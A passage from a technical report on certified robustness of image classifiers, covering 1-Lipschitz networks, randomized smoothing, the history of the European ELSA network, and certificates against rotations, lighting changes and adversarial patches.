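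Other formulas always produce an orthogonal matrix. If A is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A, then (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ is orthogonal, and so is the matrix exponential of A. The first formula is the basis of Cayley layers and the second of SOC layers. CPL layers instead include the activation function:

x − (2/‖W‖²)·Wᵀ·ReLU(Wx + b)

Here ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W. The layer is 1-Lipschitz for any W. With W = 1 and b = 0, it computes x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|, so ReLU no longer prevents the network from representing the absolute value.

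Convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position of an image, are harder to constrain because the matrix that represents a convolution is enormous and contains overlapping copies of the filter. Cayley layers use the Fourier transform to turn a convolution with wrap-around edges into many small matrix products, one per frequency, and then make each small matrix orthogonal separately. This makes training slow, but after training the weights can be computed once and stored. AOL layers then run as fast as ordinary convolutions.

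The third method changes the optimiser so that weights that start out orthogonal stay orthogonal after every training step. In two dimensions, for example, the optimiser turns a rotation matrix by a small angle, because adding a small correction to each entry generally gives a matrix that is no longer a rotation. In higher dimensions, it keeps only the part of the gradient that corresponds to such a turn, and multiplies W by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix. The method is called manifold optimisation because the set of orthogonal matrices is a manifold.

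Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, used this method to train networks with up to two billion parameters. Matrix exponentials are slow to compute, but large networks learn in small steps, so the first few terms of the series I + E + E²/2 + … are accurate enough for most updates. The resulting errors accumulate, so the program restores orthogonality after every pass through the training data.

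LipNeXt has no convolutions because nobody has yet found a way to apply manifold optimisation directly to convolution filters. Instead, it moves information across the image by shifting a quarter of its channels by one position, some in each of the four directions. Hu and colleagues support this choice with a proof that a convolution on a single channel with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with the sign reversed. Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%.

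### Enlarging the margin

A small Lipschitz constant L does not by itself enlarge the certified radii. Dividing all of a network's scores by L makes the network 1-Lipschitz, but it shrinks every margin by the same factor, so the predictions and radii do not change. Training has to enlarge the margins while L stays fixed.

To certify an image at a radius of 36/255, a 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin above √2 × 36/255, or about 0.2. The most direct loss is max(0, 0.2 − M), where M is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. A common alternative subtracts an offset from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy, so that the class has to lead by more than the offset. GloRo, which Leino, Wang and Fredrikson published in 2021, adds an extra class whose score is the second-highest score plus 0.2. The network certifies an image exactly when the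 extra class does not have the highest score.

The choice of loss can greatly change a network's clean and certified accuracy. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) trained the same 1-Lipschitz architecture on CIFAR-10 with different settings of one loss function, and no setting produced high accuracy on both measures. Clean accuracy was 93.2% with one setting that certified no images, and 76.8% with another that certified 61.7% of them.

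### From the 2024 comparison to LipNeXt

By 2024 there were many kinds of 1-Lipschitz layers, but it was hard to tell which was best because papers used different network sizes and training times. Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024), in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, tested seven of them at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa. All the networks used the same basic architecture and loss. They came in four sizes, from about 1.5 million to 100 million parameters, and each was trained for at most 24 hours on one graphics processor.

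On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, SOC layers had the highest certified accuracy, 66.3%. CPL reached 65.2%, and Cayley was the lowest of the seven methods at 61.1%. SOC is slow because each layer applies several convolutions, so Prach and colleagues recommended CPL for most purposes, and AOL or BCOP, another orthogonal layer, when inference speed matters most. Medium-sized networks usually did better than large ones, which completed fewer passes through the data in 24 hours. The comparison is therefore useful for people with limited hardware, but it doesn't establish how well the methods would perform with more computing power.

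The 66.3% result has since been surpassed. The table shows CIFAR-10 results, in percent, from Hu and colleagues. BRONet, from 2025, was the strongest of the earlier networks at the smallest radius. "Generated images" means that the training set included images from a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
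| LiResNet | 83 million | no | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

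At similar size, LipNeXt beats BRONet by only 0.6 points at 36/255 but by 3.4 points at 108/255. Its larger advantage is that it can be scaled up. On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with a billion parameters took less time per pass through the data than a BRONet with 86 million.

The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt certifies 41.2% of ImageNet test images at radius 36/255, with 57.0% clean accuracy. A second network of the same size, trained for a larger radius, certifies 22.4% at radius 1, with 41.0% clean accuracy. Hu and colleagues report improvements over earlier Lipschitz networks of 3 points at radius 36/255 and 8 points at radius 1. However, their own table includes a BRONet trained with generated images that certifies 40.7% at the smaller radius, only 0.5 points less than LipNeXt. The 8-point improvement is over a network about forty times smaller.

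### Compared with randomized smoothing

The smoothing system of Carlini and colleagues certifies 54.3% of ImageNet images at radius 1, more than twice as many as LipNeXt. But LipNeXt runs the network only once per image, while the smoothing system runs it 10,000 times.

Smoothing also differs in that its guarantee is probabilistic. At the usual failure rate of 0.1%, up to 1,000 of a million smoothing certificates could be wrong on average. A Lipschitz certificate involves no sampling, so running the program again gives the same radius, and every certificate is valid if the network has the constant that the proof assumes. Rounding errors or faulty code can still cause mistakes in both methods.

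Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% failure rate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering it would require significantly more samples. But when all n votes agree, the lower bound on the vote share is α^(1/n), where α is the failure rate, so cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of samples needed for the same radius. A more serious drawback is that smoothing needs thousands of runs at any useful failure rate.

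Mathematically the two methods are closely related, because smoothing is itself a way to enforce a Lipschitz bound. Let p(x) be the share of noisy copies of x that the base classifier assigns to some class. The derivation of the smoothing radius showed that a change δ can lower this share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(x)) − ‖δ‖/σ) at worst. Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides gives

Φ⁻¹(p(x + δ)) ≥ Φ⁻¹(p(x)) − ‖δ‖/σ

So if the score of each class is defined as G(x) = Φ⁻¹(p(x)), each score has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, whatever the base classifier is. One score can fall at that rate while another rises at the same rate, so the margin shrinks by at most 2/σ per unit of distance. Dividing the margin by this rate gives

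R = (G_A − G_B) / (2/σ) = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

which is the radius of Cohen and colleagues.

This also helps explain the gap on ImageNet. Smoothing gets its Lipschitz bound from the noise, so the base classifier can be any network, including a very accurate pretrained one, whereas a 1-Lipschitz network has to learn the task under the constraint.

### Whether more data would help

Researchers disagree about what limits 1-Lipschitz networks. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2024) argue that robustness requires larger networks as well as more data, and that existing methods tended to underfit, meaning that they did not fit their training images well. Prach and Lampert found that 1-Lipschitz networks can fit CIFAR-10 robustly if they train for long enough. After 3,000 passes over the training images without the usual random crops and flips,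 one network certified almost all of them, even at radius 1. It did much worse on test images, so the problem in this case was generalisation.

LipNeXt gives some support to both views. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, making the network larger eventually raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, a sign of overfitting. On ImageNet, which has far more training images, both accuracies were still rising at two billion parameters.

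Prach and Lampert also proved that robust classification can require far more data than ordinary classification. In their construction, every input has d values. The first d − 1 are randomly +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination. The last value is tiny, and its sign always matches the label. An ordinary classifier can always predict the label correctly from the last value. A robust classifier can't rely on that value, because an attacker can set it to zero, so it has to predict the label from the others. For combinations that did not occur in training, its predictions are no better than chance on average. With 50,000 training examples, 23 values per input are enough to keep the average robust accuracy of any learning method below 51%, although a perfectly robust classifier exists.

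CIFAR-10 has something in common with this construction, although real images are not built this way. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 components and removed the 512 along which the images vary most. The rest contain only about 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network trained on them was 85% accurate. Small changes can erase such faint signals, so a robust network cannot rely on them. This makes it plausible that robust networks need more data, though it does not show how much more.

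In experiments on subsets of CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 by about 5 percentage points, with total computation held constant. Extra computation without extra data helped much less. The gains from more data must eventually shrink because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and they did shrink on MNIST, where accuracy is already high.

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so a larger training set requires generated ones. In the table above, generated images add 7.7 points to BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 and 6 points to that of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt. These gains are smaller than the trend for real images would suggest. According to Prach and Lampert, the 2024 recipe added a million generated images and reached 78.1%. LiResNet, the network it used, certifies 69.8% without them. The training set became 21 times as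 large, about 4.4 doublings, so each doubling added roughly 1.9 points. Lower image quality and the flattening of the curve could both contribute to the smaller gains. Prach and Lampert also found that the gains from generated images eventually diminish if the network stays the same size.

The recipe used a model trained on 940 million images to filter these generated images, and LipNeXt used the same generated set. LipNeXt's 81.7% result therefore depends indirectly on much more data than CIFAR-10 contains.

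Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far additional data and computation could raise empirical robustness. As Brau and colleagues summarise the result, the adversarially trained network that reached 74% on CIFAR-10 took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. The fitted trend levels off near 90%, and closing the gap would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many. Extrapolating that far is very uncertain, and the estimate does not apply directly to ℓ2 certificates because it measures accuracy under attack in the ℓ∞ norm. Still, it is hard to see why scaling would achieve provable robustness with less computation. In his 2025 talk to ELSA, Brau listed the scaling of robustness among the field's open challenges.

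## How guarantees became a goal of European AI networks, 2018 to 2026

ELSA grew out of ELLIS, a network whose founders were worried about talent and money. In April 2018, leading European machine learning researchers called for a European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems in the *ELLIS Open Letter* (2018), which does not mention making models robust. They wrote that many of the top laboratories were in North America, that China and North America were investing far more than Europe, and that US companies were constantly trying to recruit Europe's best people. They proposed an intergovernmental organisation like the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, with sites in the partner countries. Each site could need about €100 million for infrastructure and an annual budget growing to €30 million over ten years.

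The founders established ELLIS as a society on 6 December 2018, during a machine learning conference in Montreal. ELLIS (2018) announced plans for a research network, a European PhD programme and a contact point for industry. Robust AI comes up only once in the announcement, when an executive of the engineering company Bosch describes his company's work.

### Trustworthy AI and the first networks

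Robustness entered EU policy separately, through guidelines that a High-Level Expert Group on AI, set up by the European Commission, presented on 8 April 2019. The first draft had drawn more than 500 comments. The summary on the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) describes trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, in both a technical and a social sense. The group also listed seven requirements, including "technical robustness and safety" and "human agency and oversight". These phrases are general and don't call for mathematical proofs, so a developer might reasonably try to satisfy them by testing.

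The Commission also began to fund AI networks of excellence, which connect research groups in different countries. ELLIS (2021) lists the March 2020 decision to fund one of them, ELISE, among its own milestones. According to ELLIS Freiburg's *What is ELSA?*, a framework for trusted AI came from ELISE, and ELSA later developed it with a specific focus on safety and security. TAILOR, another early network, covered the 2019 guidelines in its reference material. *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, the entry on them, describes them as an influential document that set the stage for the field.

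Both networks were therefore interested in trustworthy AI. That aim is much broader than provable robustness, so it does not show that either network had made certificates a goal.

ELSA's grant objective, published in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists three grand challenges, the first of which is "Robustness guarantees and certification". The other two concern collaborative learning that protects private data, and human oversight of automated decisions. ELSA's founders wanted to pursue all three in health, autonomous driving, robotics, cybersecurity, multimedia and document processing.

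### Members, dates and budget

Mario Fritz of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken coordinated ELSA, which had 26 founding members in eight countries. CORDIS lists CISPA, 18 participants and seven partners; the partners are all in Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The founding members included ETH Zurich and the University of Oxford, where researchers had developed several of the verification and training methods described earlier, and the University of Cagliari, where Battista Biggio worked on evasion attacks. Companies such as the robot maker PAL Robotics also belonged to the network.

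The network began to expand in June 2025. The University of Freiburg's *Fifteen research institutions and universities join the renowned Network of Excellence "ELSA"* lists the new members, including the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, where Prach and Lampert had studied 1-Lipschitz networks.

ELSA's term ran from 1 September 2022 to 31 August 2026. The University of Oxford gives the original end date, 31 August 2025. The consortium argued for at least one more year in the official report on the first 18 months, CORDIS's *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI*, and the Commission later agreed. Engel (2025) announced the extension on behalf of CISPA in *European research network of excellence "ELSA" extended until August 2026*.

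The University of Cagliari's *ELSA Project* puts the budget at €7,434,058.75, which PAL Robotics rounds to €7.4 million. It is unclear whether the figure is the total cost or only the EU's share. Spread evenly over 26 members and four years, it comes to about €71,000 per member per year, roughly the cost of one junior researcher. Much of the research ELSA's members published probably had other funding as well, so it would be misleading to credit all of it to this grant.

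### Why ELSA wanted proofs

ELSA explained its reasoning in a strategic research agenda, *Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI*, dated 31 August 2023. Biggio and Fritz were among the agenda's five editors. Mark Niklas Müller of ETH Zurich, who had worked on the certified training method SABR, was a contributor.

The networks argue that machine learning usually aims for good results on average, whereas an attacker looks for the inputs on which a system does worst. Defences that merely seem to work lead to an arms race, because someone may break them later. ELSA calls this "neither satisfying nor sustainable" and prefers methods that permanently eliminate whole types of attack. ELLIS Freiburg likewise says that relying on heuristics alone is "susceptible to arms races".

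The defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018 illustrate the danger, although adversarial training has held up without a proof.

ELSA wanted guarantees for more than classifiers. Besides differential privacy, its agenda mentions Byzantine-resilient methods, which let many participants train a model together even if a limited number of them behave arbitrarily badly. Its example of a certified robustness method is the randomized smoothing of Cohen and colleagues.

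ELSA also concedes that guarantees are not "a silver bullet". Each depends on a formal description of the attacker, which may be unrealistic, so researchers still need to study attacks. A useful guarantee may also reduce performance too much. In that case ELSA recommends extensive testing and ordinary safety engineering, such as redundant components and monitoring. Testing cannot cover every traffic situation, however. With finite training data, it may even be impossible to combine high accuracy with strong robustness.

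### From certification to technical robustness

The agenda changed the names of the grand challenges:

| Grand challenge in the grant text | Research programme in the grant text | Grand challenge in the 2023 agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness guarantees and certification | Technical robustness and safety | Technical Robustness and Safety |
| Private and robust collaborative learning at scale | Privacy preserving techniques and infrastructures | Robust Private Collaborative Learning |
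| Human-in-the-loop decision making | Human agency and oversight | Human Agency and Oversight |

The first and third challenges took their names from the research programmes, and these names match two of the seven requirements from 2019. The agenda's opening summary still describes the first challenge as "the development of robustness guarantees and certificates", but the challenge had broadened to cover four topics, one of which was certifiable machine learning.

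ELSA also wanted a way to test the security of models under many scenarios chosen in advance, including deliberate attacks and natural changes such as snow or an unfamiliar city. It acknowledged in its agenda that "formal evaluation methods do not scale to more realistic, complex models". Attacks and other empirical tests do scale, but ELSA noted that they typically overestimate robustness and sometimes fail without anyone noticing. Its researchers were therefore developing methods that combine proofs and tests. They had also built debugging tools that detect when an attack has failed for technical reasons, such as a faulty optimisation, so that people are less likely to mistake a weak attack for a strong defence.

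Uncertainty estimation was also new. It can identify unreliable answers so that a person can make the decision instead. ELSA mentions Bayesian methods, which assign probabilities to many possible settings of a model, and conformal prediction, which can return a set of classes that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. As with the calibrated shortcuts for randomized smoothing, the conformal guarantee holds only on average, not for each input.

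The fourth topic was how robustness, privacy, fairness and explainability affect one another. ELSA cited some studies in which robustness conflicts with fairness, and others in which privacy conflicts with both fairness and transparency. It wanted mathematical bounds on such trade-offs.

The broader challenge was probably more realistic, because if formal methods cannot handle the models people use, a programme devoted only to certificates would have little to offer for those models in the near term. But the change also made it easier to claim success, since a better attack or uncertainty estimate now counted as progress even if it provided no guarantee.

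### Five problems for certifiable learning

ELSA set out five open problems in certifiable learning. It gave no numerical target for any of them, so whether one is solved is a matter of judgement.

Most certificates limit the ℓp norm of the change to the pixel values, which is a poor measure of many harmless changes. If a white vertical stripe on a black background moves one pixel to the right in a 32×32 colour image, one column turns black and another turns white, so 2 × 32 × 3 = 192 values change by the full range of 1. The ℓ2 norm of this change is √192, or about 13.9, almost a hundred times the common radius of 36/255, yet a viewer would hardly notice the change.

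ELSA wanted certificates for changes in lighting or the position of objects, and for other measures of similarity. One is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and can measure how close two words are in meaning. Another is the Mahalanobis distance:

√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

Here δ is the change and Σ describes how the data vary. A change of 0.1 counts as 0.2 in a direction where the data have a standard deviation of 0.5, but as 10 where the standard deviation is 0.01. A limit in this distance therefore permits only tiny changes in directions where the data hardly vary. Prach and Lampert found that ordinary networks can classify well from such directions, so an attacker might exploit them with changes that exceed the limit.

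**Beyond supervised learning.** Labelling large datasets is expensive, and many neural networks now learn from unlabelled data to turn an input x into a list of numbers h(x), a representation that other programs can use. ELSA wanted to define and certify robustness for the representation itself. A natural requirement is that ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ stays small for every permitted x′. If x′ is within ε of x, a Lipschitz bound L would keep this distance to at most L·ε. Deciding how small the distance must be is harder, because a representation, unlike a classifier, has no boundary at which an answer changes until someone chooses a task for it.

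**Distribution shift.** An ordinary certificate does not establish that a model trained on sunny streets will work in snow, because a snowy photograph may be far from every training image. One standard way to formalise the wider problem is to look for the worst average loss over a whole set of possible data sources:

max over Q with D(P, Q) ≤ ρ of the average loss on Q

P is the source of the training data, D measures how different two sources are, and ρ is the permitted difference. The set has to include realistic snow but not every conceivable image. ELSA identified translating practical requirements into mathematics in this way as the first difficulty, and finding algorithms that can compute a guarantee as the next. It expected that causal reasoning might help.

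ELSA planned to investigate how well certification works with larger inputs, deeper networks and various activation functions in realistic tasks such as object detection. Scale was still a problem three years later, when the leading program in the 2026 verification competition left more than a third of the questions about small vision transformers unsolved. ELSA also hoped to extend certification to training, where an attacker might tamper with the examples a model learns from. This is even harder, because a proof would have to cover the whole training process instead of one finished network.

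ELSA planned to study how exact and approximate methods trade efficiency against precision, and suggested combining them through branch and bound. It also included statistical estimates that may be unsound, which it considered sufficient for many applications. Unlike the radii from standard randomized smoothing, such estimates are not certificates in this report's sense.

### Benchmarks that test but do not prove

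ELSA intended its benchmarks to measure progress. The common platform opened in June 2023, and CORDIS reports that all six areas of application had published datasets and metrics there by February 2024. Two of them belong to the challenge on technical robustness.

The Max Planck Society and the car parts maker Valeo led the work on driving. Models had to identify the type of object to which each pixel belongs, such as a road or a pedestrian, or draw boxes around objects. ELSA planned to compare models trained on the same data under four conditions:

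- natural disturbances such as sun glare, bad weather or a dirty sensor;
- an unfamiliar city or camera;
- objects of a kind that did not occur in training;
- situations in which a model should recognise its own uncertainty.

One planned metric for detecting unfamiliar objects is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar object a higher warning score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Another is the false-alarm rate at a fixed detection rate. All the planned metrics, including ordinary accuracy, summarise results on a finite set of images.

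ELLIS Freiburg describes the aim of this work as "provably robust perception systems", but none of the metrics in the agenda measures provable robustness, so a model could rank first without a proof of robustness for any image.

The malware benchmark tested programs that detect malicious Android apps. It had three tracks, two for deliberate attacks and one for natural change over time, as new kinds of malware appear. ELSA wanted to know whether defences against deliberate attacks also help against natural change, which would reduce the need for constant retraining. In the attack tracks, an attacker could, for instance, add a limited number of API calls (requests from an app to the operating system), provided the malware still worked.

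The main metrics were precision, the share of alarms that are correct, recall, the share of malware found, and F1, which combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

F1 and the Area Under Time are again results of tests rather than proofs. A precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 give an F1 of 0.72. The Area Under Time summarises how a score such as F1 changes over time. If F1 falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and then to 0.5 at equal intervals, the area, scaled to a maximum of 1, is 0.7.

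Proofs would have been possible for at least some detectors. Suppose a linear detector adds up a weight for every feature found in an app and raises an alarm if the total is positive. An attacker who may add k features lowers the total most by choosing the k absent features with the most negative weights. If the total is 2.0 and the most negative weights among the absent features are −0.9, −0.6, −0.4 and −0.2, three additions reduce it to 0.1 and a fourth to −0.1. The alarm is therefore certified for up to three additions. Deep networks need verification software, but α,β-CROWN solved every malware problem in the 2026 competition, so such proofs can be feasible for deep malware detectors too.

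For privacy, ELSA planned to evaluate formal differential privacy guarantees as well as resistance to attacks. But researchers who wanted to compare robustness proofs had to look elsewhere, mainly to the verification competition.

### Publications, tools and successors

In its first 18 months, ELSA produced more than 120 open-access publications. Engel counted over 220 papers by June 2025. Angelov later reported in *ELSA*, a presentation of the project, that 80% of its publications had appeared at leading venues and that the network had produced more than 60 pieces of software. Two calls for industry gave twelve start-ups and small companies €60,000 each, or €720,000 in total.

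These figures cover everything from privacy to deepfakes, so they are a poor measure of progress on certification. On that, CORDIS mentions more efficient methods that apply to a wider range of systems, but gives no figures. CTBENCH, which ELSA helped to fund, compares certified training methods. It is a clearer contribution because it corrected inflated claims and gave researchers a common library. Angelov also lists a 2025 paper by Anani, Lorenz, Fritz and Schiele that uses randomized smoothing to certify explanations pixel by pixel. These explanations mark the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, and without a guarantee, a small change to the image might alter the explanation.

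The members did not regard the problem as solved. At ELSA's 2025 general assembly, Brau subtitled his talk on certification "Are We There Yet?"

Angelov announced an update of the research agenda for 2025, but version 1.0 still appears to be the latest one published. Adra, the European association for AI, data and robotics, did update a broader agenda to which ELSA had contributed, the *Strategic Research, Innovation, and Deployment Agenda 2025-2027* (2026). In April 2026, four months before ELSA's term ended, CORDIS had published only the report on its first 18 months.

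Several projects continue ELSA's collaborations. Angelov lists ELLIOT, an EU project on foundation models that handle several kinds of data, and ELLE, a proposal to the EU's Marie Curie programme that was in negotiation. Another EU proposal was under review, and an application to the German research ministry was in preparation. Angelov describes none of them as a project on robustness certificates.

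## Guarantees beyond small pixel changes

ELSA wanted certificates for changes that occur in ordinary camera use, such as a tilted object or different lighting, but an ℓp limit describes these badly. If someone rotates a 224×224 photograph by 5°, the content at the middle of each edge moves by almost 10 pixels. Where white replaces black, pixel values change by 1, the full range. An ℓ∞ ball around the original must then have a radius of 1 to include the rotated photograph. That ball contains every possible image, including photographs of other things, so no useful classifier could be robust on it.

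Brightness changes cause the same difficulty. Raising every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 25 grey levels hardly affects what a person sees, but the change has an ℓ2 length of 5.4, almost 40 times the common radius of 36/255. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* that a ball large enough to contain such images is usually too large for a verifier to prove anything about it.

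But many of these changes depend on only a few numbers. A rotation has one angle, and a lighting change can be approximated by two numbers, brightness and contrast. A certificate can therefore cover a range of angles or brightness levels instead of a ball of pixel values.

### Brightness and contrast

A change in contrast and brightness turns each pixel value x into a·x + b. A verifier can treat this formula as an extra first layer, with a and b as the only uncertain inputs. For a colour image from CIFAR-10, this reduces the number of uncertain inputs from 3,072 to two, so the verifier can feasibly split the input region into small pieces.

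Randomized smoothing can also certify robustness to brightness changes. The program makes many copies of the image, adds a random shift b with standard deviation σ to each copy, equally across all its pixels, and takes a vote over the copies. An attacker's shift and the random shift add up, so the earlier proof applies with the brightness shift in place of ‖δ‖. For σ = 0.2 and a 90% vote, the certified shift is 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.256, or 65 grey levels on every value. The guarantee requires that no values are cut off at black or white, because shifts no longer add up exactly once a camera has overexposed part of the image.

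### Rotating a single pixel

Rotation is harder because pixel values do not depend linearly on the angle. To rotate an image by θ, a program takes each pixel position in the new image, turns it back by θ and looks up the original image there. A position (i, j), measured from the centre, comes from

(i·cos θ + j·sin θ, −i·sin θ + j·cos θ)

This point usually lies between pixels. Bilinear interpolation, the usual remedy, blends the four nearest pixels and gives closer ones more weight.

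Take a black image with a white horizontal line, one pixel thick, through its centre. The pixel on the line ten places to the right of the centre has i = 10 and j = 0, so the program looks up a point 10·sin θ pixels away from the line. Its new value is

v(θ) = max(0, 1 − 10·sin θ)

which is 1 at 0°, 0.48 at 3° and 0 from 5.74° onwards.

A verifier needs two straight lines for every pixel, one that never exceeds v and one that never falls below it. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) describes Super-DeepG, a program developed at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA that computes these lines by sampling and then correcting. For angles from 0° to 10°, the lower line can be found as follows.

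1. Sample v at 0°, 5° and 10°, which gives 1, 0.128 and 0. Choose the line that stays below all the samples and is as close to them as possible on average. Here this is 0.257 − 0.0257·θ, with θ in degrees. It fits the samples but is wrong between them: at 5.74° the line is at 0.109, while v is 0.
2. Bound how fast the gap between v and the line can change. Here the limit is 0.149 per degree.
3. Divide the range into ten pieces of 1° and compute the gap in the middle of each. The lowest value is −0.090, at 6.5°. Half a degree further on, the gap can be at most 0.074 lower, so lowering the line by 0.164 makes it valid everywhere.

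With a hundred pieces, lowering the line by 0.117 is enough, which is close to the ideal 0.109. An ordinary verifier then receives the lines for all the pixels. Because the lines all depend on the same angle, the verifier can account for the pixels changing together.

The example also shows interpolation error. The original contains only black and white, but the image rotated by 3° contains a medium grey. A real camera tilted by 3° might record a different value, and the certificate covers only images that the formula produces.

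Interpolation also complicates randomized smoothing. Rotating an image by 3° and then by 2° blurs it twice, so the result differs from a single 5° rotation. The random angle used in smoothing and the attacker's angle therefore do not add up the way brightness shifts do, and a valid proof has to bound the resulting difference separately.

### From flat images to moving cameras

A camera in a car or aircraft also turns and moves in three dimensions. Durand and colleagues, who work at the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, extended the same approach to flat objects such as traffic signs and runways. A homography, a formula that also describes perspective, relates two photographs of a flat surface. If a camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, the content at the centre of the image moves by f·tan ψ pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. For f = 1,000,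 a turn of 1° moves it by about 17 pixels.

The table shows the share of test images certified. The first two rows cover rotation within the image plane, and the others cover camera movement.

| Task | Permitted change | Certified | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | rotation from −10° to 10° | 65% | Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet | rotation from −5° to 5° | 18% | Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues |
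| Handwritten digits | sideways turn up to 5° | 25% | Durand and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | sideways turn up to 5° | 7% | Durand and colleagues |
| Traffic signs | sideways turn up to 5° | 0% | Durand and colleagues |
| Runway visibility | movement of 10 cm | 16% | Durand and colleagues |
| Runway visibility | rotation of 1° | 1% | Durand and colleagues |

The 65% is encouraging because the network is only 74% accurate on unaltered images. But the network is small, with five layers and, based on the listed layer sizes, about 670,000 parameters. Super-DeepG took 1.9 seconds per image and the older program DeepG took about 40 minutes, but Super-DeepG ran on a graphics card and DeepG on an ordinary processor. The TinyImageNet network was 59% accurate on unaltered images and was not trained for rotations. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues tested both networks on only 100 images.

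The runway classifier predicts whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. Its developers had not trained it for robustness, so better results may be possible. The low figures also don't show that it would fail on the remaining images. Durand and colleagues used a verifier that is complete only for the bounds on the pixel values, and those bounds also allow images that no camera movement would produce. The verifier also timed out on many questions about the traffic sign networks.

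The proofs assume a flat scene, a known lens and an unobstructed view. They also need a rule for filling in the parts of the scene that enter the frame when the camera turns. On CIFAR-10, for turns of up to 2.5°, 34% of images were certified when these areas were filled with black, and 42% when the nearest pixels were repeated. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) extends geometric verification to controllers that act on camera images in which several objects change at once.

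Snow, fog and lens flare have no comparably simple formula. One solution is to produce them with an image generator and certify the model over a range of the generator's settings, but the guarantee then covers only the effects that the generator can create.

### Patches

An attacker who puts a sticker on a traffic sign can set the pixels in a small part of the image to any value. A 32×32 patch covers about 2% of a 224×224 photograph but contains 3,072 values, as many as a whole CIFAR-10 image, so the total change can have an ℓ2 length of up to 55. Certificates against patches therefore limit the area that changes rather than the size of the change.

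In a simple method proposed by Levine and Feizi in 2020, a classifier predicts the class from one narrow vertical band of the image at a time, and each position of the band gives one vote. An image 32 pixels wide gives 32 votes if the bands wrap around the edges. If the bands are 4 pixels wide, a patch 5 pixels wide touches at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of them. The patch can switch at most 8 votes from the winner to a rival, so a lead of more than 16 votes proves that it cannot change the result. On CIFAR-10 with 5×5 patches, the method certified about 58% of images and had an accuracy of about 84% on images without patches.

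PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, works with much larger networks. It covers parts of the image with masks, chosen so that at least one of them hides the patch completely wherever it is. The program works in two rounds:

1. It classifies the image under each mask separately. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose answer is in the minority and adds every other mask to it in turn. If the minority answer survives all these additions, the program returns it. Otherwise it returns the majority answer.

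An image is certified if the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks. Suppose an attacker adds a patch to a certified image, and one mask leads to a wrong minority answer. In the second round, the program also adds the mask that hides the patch. The input is then the same as the clean image under those two masks, so the classifier gives the right answer and the program rejects the wrong one. If the right answer is in the minority, the mask that hides the patch produces it. Adding any second mask leaves that answer unchanged for the same reason, so the program accepts it.

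On ImageNet, PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the image, with 83.9% accuracy on unaltered images. It used a vision transformer with about 86 million parameters. The proof uses no random sampling and does not depend on the architecture, but it assumes a single patch whose maximum size is known in advance. With 36 masks, certifying one image takes up to 666 runs of the network.

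### Boxes around objects

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. Brau and colleagues mention attacks that move these boxes or make them collapse. A useful proof must therefore show that the detector still reports the object, gives it the right class and puts the box in roughly the right place.

Intersection over union, the usual measure of position, is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Many benchmarks count a box as correct if this is at least 0.5. If the true box measures 10×10 pixels and a verifier has proven that each edge of the predicted box is at most one pixel off, the worst case is that all four edges move inwards. The intersection over union is then 64/100 = 0.64, so the box still counts as correct.

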